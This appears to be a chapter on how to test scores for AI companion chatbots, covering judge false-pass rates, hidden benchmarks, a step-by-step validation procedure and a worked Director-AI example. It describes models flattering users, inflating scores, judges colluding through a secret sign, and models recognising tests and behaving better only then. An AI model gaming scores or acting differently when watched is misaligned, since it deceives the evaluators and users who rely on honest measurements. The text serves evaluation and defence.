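The judge passed a third fewer failed attempts with RubricForge, although the paper describes the drop as about half. The difference was only three attempts, so it could easily be chance. On a set of online shopping tasks, the judge passed 22 of 47 failed attempts with RubricForge and 23 with generic instructions.

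The column for successful attempts is more worrying. With generic instructions, the judge passed 17 per cent of the failures and 20 per cent of the successes, so its verdicts gave almost no indication of which attempts had succeeded. Nine of the eleven attempts it passed were failures. Testers should always report the share of good work passed as well as the false-pass rate, because a judge that rejected everything would have a false-pass rate of zero.

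The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had also produced the attempts. A stronger judge would probably do better. The measure works for any judge whose verdicts testers can compare with known outcomes. For a relational score, testers could ask counsellors to pick out replies that would harm the user, then count how many of those the judge passes.

### Why an evaluator might hide the questions

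All these tests use a fixed set of texts, and a developer who knows the set can prepare for it. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, analyses this as a game. The evaluator announces how the test will work, the developer builds a model to score as well as possible, and then the evaluator runs the test.

Suppose people bring a companion chatbot four kinds of trouble equally often: grief, quarrels, money and illness. An evaluator tests the chatbot only on grief and quarrels. If she publishes her questions, the developer gains nothing by improving the chatbot's advice on money or illness. Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed, published test that leaves something out has this weakness, because a neglected task can always matter enough to make the developer's best choice bad for society.

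If the evaluator keeps the list secret and announces that she will draw one topic from it at random, a developer who thinks any of the four topics could be on the list will work on all four. The hidden test therefore improves the chatbot's advice on money and illness, even though the evaluator has no questions about them.

This works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. The paper gives a limit on how far the resulting model can fall short of the best one for society:

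shortfall ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task. D measures the gap between what the developer expects on the test and what matters to people, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Keeping the list secret will not make a developer prepare for illness if they have never thought about it.

### Less comparable scores from one round to the next

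Drawing tasks at random makes the score noisy. If a model's results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator draws k tasks from a large pool, the average has a standard deviation of about σ/√k. If the next round uses a new draw, the difference between the same model's scores in the two rounds has a standard deviation about √2 times as large.

Drawing more tasks reduces the noise, but each round also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. Over time the developer learns the list and can specialise again. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper limit on the resulting loss is proportional to

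kt / (kt + N)

after t rounds, where N is the number of tasks that exist. The table works this out for a σ of 20 points and 400 tasks.

| Tasks drawn per round | Typical change in an unchanged model's score between rounds | Limit on the loss after 16 rounds, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 points | 4% |
| 5 | 13 points | 17% |
| 25 | 6 points | 50% |

With 25 tasks, a five-point gain that a developer announces since the last round may come from the new draw of tasks rather than a better model. Comparing two models in the same round is safer because both are tested on the same tasks.

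The evaluator can also add tasks from neglected areas, which makes the developer's knowledge of the old list less useful. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, the loss kept growing without such updates, but with them it peaked and then shrank. Faster updates let the evaluator draw more tasks per round and so publish steadier scores. The worst results came from showing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

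Hidden tests have drawbacks that this analysis mostly leaves out. Outsiders cannot check the questions, so they have to trust the evaluator. The analysis also assumes that a higher score on a task means better performance on it. Secrecy protects against a developer who prepares only for the test, but if a judge gives flattery high marks, flattery will work on every hidden question. Similarly, stubbornness would still work on the Pander Score's unpublished propositions.

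### A procedure for testing a score

These methods and the failures in earlier sections suggest a procedure that starts with steps needing only a handful of replies. A tester can then reject a bad score before putting much work into it.

1. **Name the target and an independent check on it.** For a score that claims to measure whether a companion gives trustworthy advice, the check could be a panel of counsellors who read the conversations without seeing the scores. It can be slow and expensive, since it only has to cover a sample. Without any such check, the other steps can show that a score is inconsistent, but not that it is right.
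2. **Change the tone but not the content.** Have one language model write the same advice in a warm and a flat version, and ask a person to confirm that the advice is the same. A score for accuracy or trustworthiness should stay put.
3. **Change the content but not the tone.** Replace a correct statement with a false one, or sound advice with harmful advice, and leave the rest alone. The score should fall. Some of the users in the test should be right and others wrong, or a score that rewards constant disagreement will pass.
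4. **Submit an empty but pleasant reply.** Answer every message with something like "That sounds like a lot, and I'm so glad you told me." The result shows how many points a chatbot can get without helping anyone. If the empty reply gets 60 out of 100, a chatbot with 70 has much less to boast about.
5. **Swap the judge or simulator.** Use a model from a different company and see whether the ranking survives. If the score falls sharply, as CARE's did on one empathy test, the tester should also score an untrained model with both judges, in case the new one is merely stricter.
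6. **Add colluders.** This step applies when judges rate one another. Instruct a few of them to favour any reply that contains a secret sign, as in the greenbeard test, and measure how much of the total weight they end up with.
7. **Optimise hard against the score.** Generate a few hundred replies to each message and keep the one with the highest score, or train a small model on the score. Apply the independent check at several points along the way. If the score keeps rising after the check has levelled off or started to fall, the score is no longer safe to optimise beyond that point.
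8. **Keep a hidden set and refresh it.** Publish the method and a few examples, keep most of the test messages secret, and replace some of them every round. Add cases from complaints by real users, since these reveal what the old set left out.

Optimising against the score is the most informative step because it can find tricks the tester has not thought of, such as Meta's assistant saying goodbye prematurely. The tester also needs the independent check most at this step, because the score itself will look excellent.

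### The first four steps applied to Director-AI

The customer from the previous section again believes that a two-year warranty lasts three years. The table uses Director-AI's default weights and default pass mark of 0.5. The H_logical and H_factual values are invented for illustration, so the coherence scores show what the formula produces from plausible inputs and are not measurements of the software.

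| Step | Reply | H_logical (invented) | H_factual (invented) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target and check | Target: the customer learns the true terms. Check: a person compares the reply with the warranty. | – | – | – |
| 2. Change the tone | Blunt and true: "No. It lasted two years and has expired." | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.44, fails |
| | Warm and true: "I can see why you'd expect three years. It was two, so I'm afraid it has expired." | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.56, passes |
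| 3. Change the content | Warm and false: "I can see why you'd expect three years. It is three, so I'm happy to say it's still valid." | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.73, passes |
| 4. Empty but pleasant | "Thank you so much for getting in touch! We love hearing from our customers." | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80, passes |

The two true replies tell the customer the same thing, but only the warm one passes. This assumes that softer wording makes the contradiction harder for the contradiction-checking model to detect, which a tester would have to confirm. The problem could be worse in an installation without that model, because Director-AI then compares the words in the two texts, and rewording a reply changes its words. Director-AI's *Real-time LLM hallucination guardrail* reports an accuracy of about 55 per cent for this word comparison.

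The score should fall when the content changes from true to false, but it rises by 0.17. The empty reply scores highest. Director-AI's *CoherenceScorer* defines both inputs as probabilities of contradiction, and a reply that makes no claims cannot contradict the customer or the documents.

The empty reply's inputs could be higher than 0.20. Director-AI's *Evidence & Fallback* describes a raw scale from 0, where the source text implies the reply, to 1, where it contradicts the reply. An irrelevant reply might score in the middle. Even if both inputs were 0.5, the empty reply's coherence would be 0.5, which still passes and is still higher than the blunt correction's score.

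Anyone with the software could replace the invented inputs with real ones in an afternoon. They should use messages from several dozen customers, because one example cannot show how often the formula is wrong.

### Tricks that nobody thought to test

A test detects only the gaming that its designer imagines or an optimiser happens to find. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their twelve alterations are fixed and that a model trained against a score may learn others. They recommend adding an opponent that searches for new ways to inflate the score. The statement-by-statement score had no failures in 30 tests, but this therefore means only that six known tricks did not work, and an opponent with a week and a large budget might find one that does.

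A published test can also be gamed. If a company knows which pairs of warm and flat replies the tester will use, it can train its judge to score those pairs equally while still scoring other pairs unequally. Hiding the pairs helps for a while, but every published result reveals a little about them.

### When the model recognises the test

Models sometimes write in their private reasoning that a conversation looks like a test, according to outside evaluators and the system cards that AI developers publish with new models. Noticing a test is gaming only if the model then behaves differently than it usually does.

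If it does behave better, the test understates its failures. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. In the others it fails as often as it does with real users, at a rate f. The test then measures

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × f

A model that flatters 10 per cent of its real users, but recognises 80 per cent of the tests and doesn't flatter in those, will show a failure rate of 2 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 10 per cent. A developer who compares two models could also mistake one model's better recognition of tests for better behaviour.

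Testers can look for gaming with pairs of messages that differ only in a sign that somebody will rate the reply. A consistent difference between the replies shows that the model responds to the sign. If the replies don't differ, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have taken both messages for a test.

A bad score is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. If a chatbot flatters people even when it may have detected a test, it probably flatters them in ordinary use too, unless it treated an artificial scenario as role-play. A good score is weakest as evidence when the test is obvious. Many relational tests are easy to recognise because a simulated user who explains a crisis in tidy paragraphs does not write much like a real person in distress. Tests built from real conversations, such as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, should be harder to spot.
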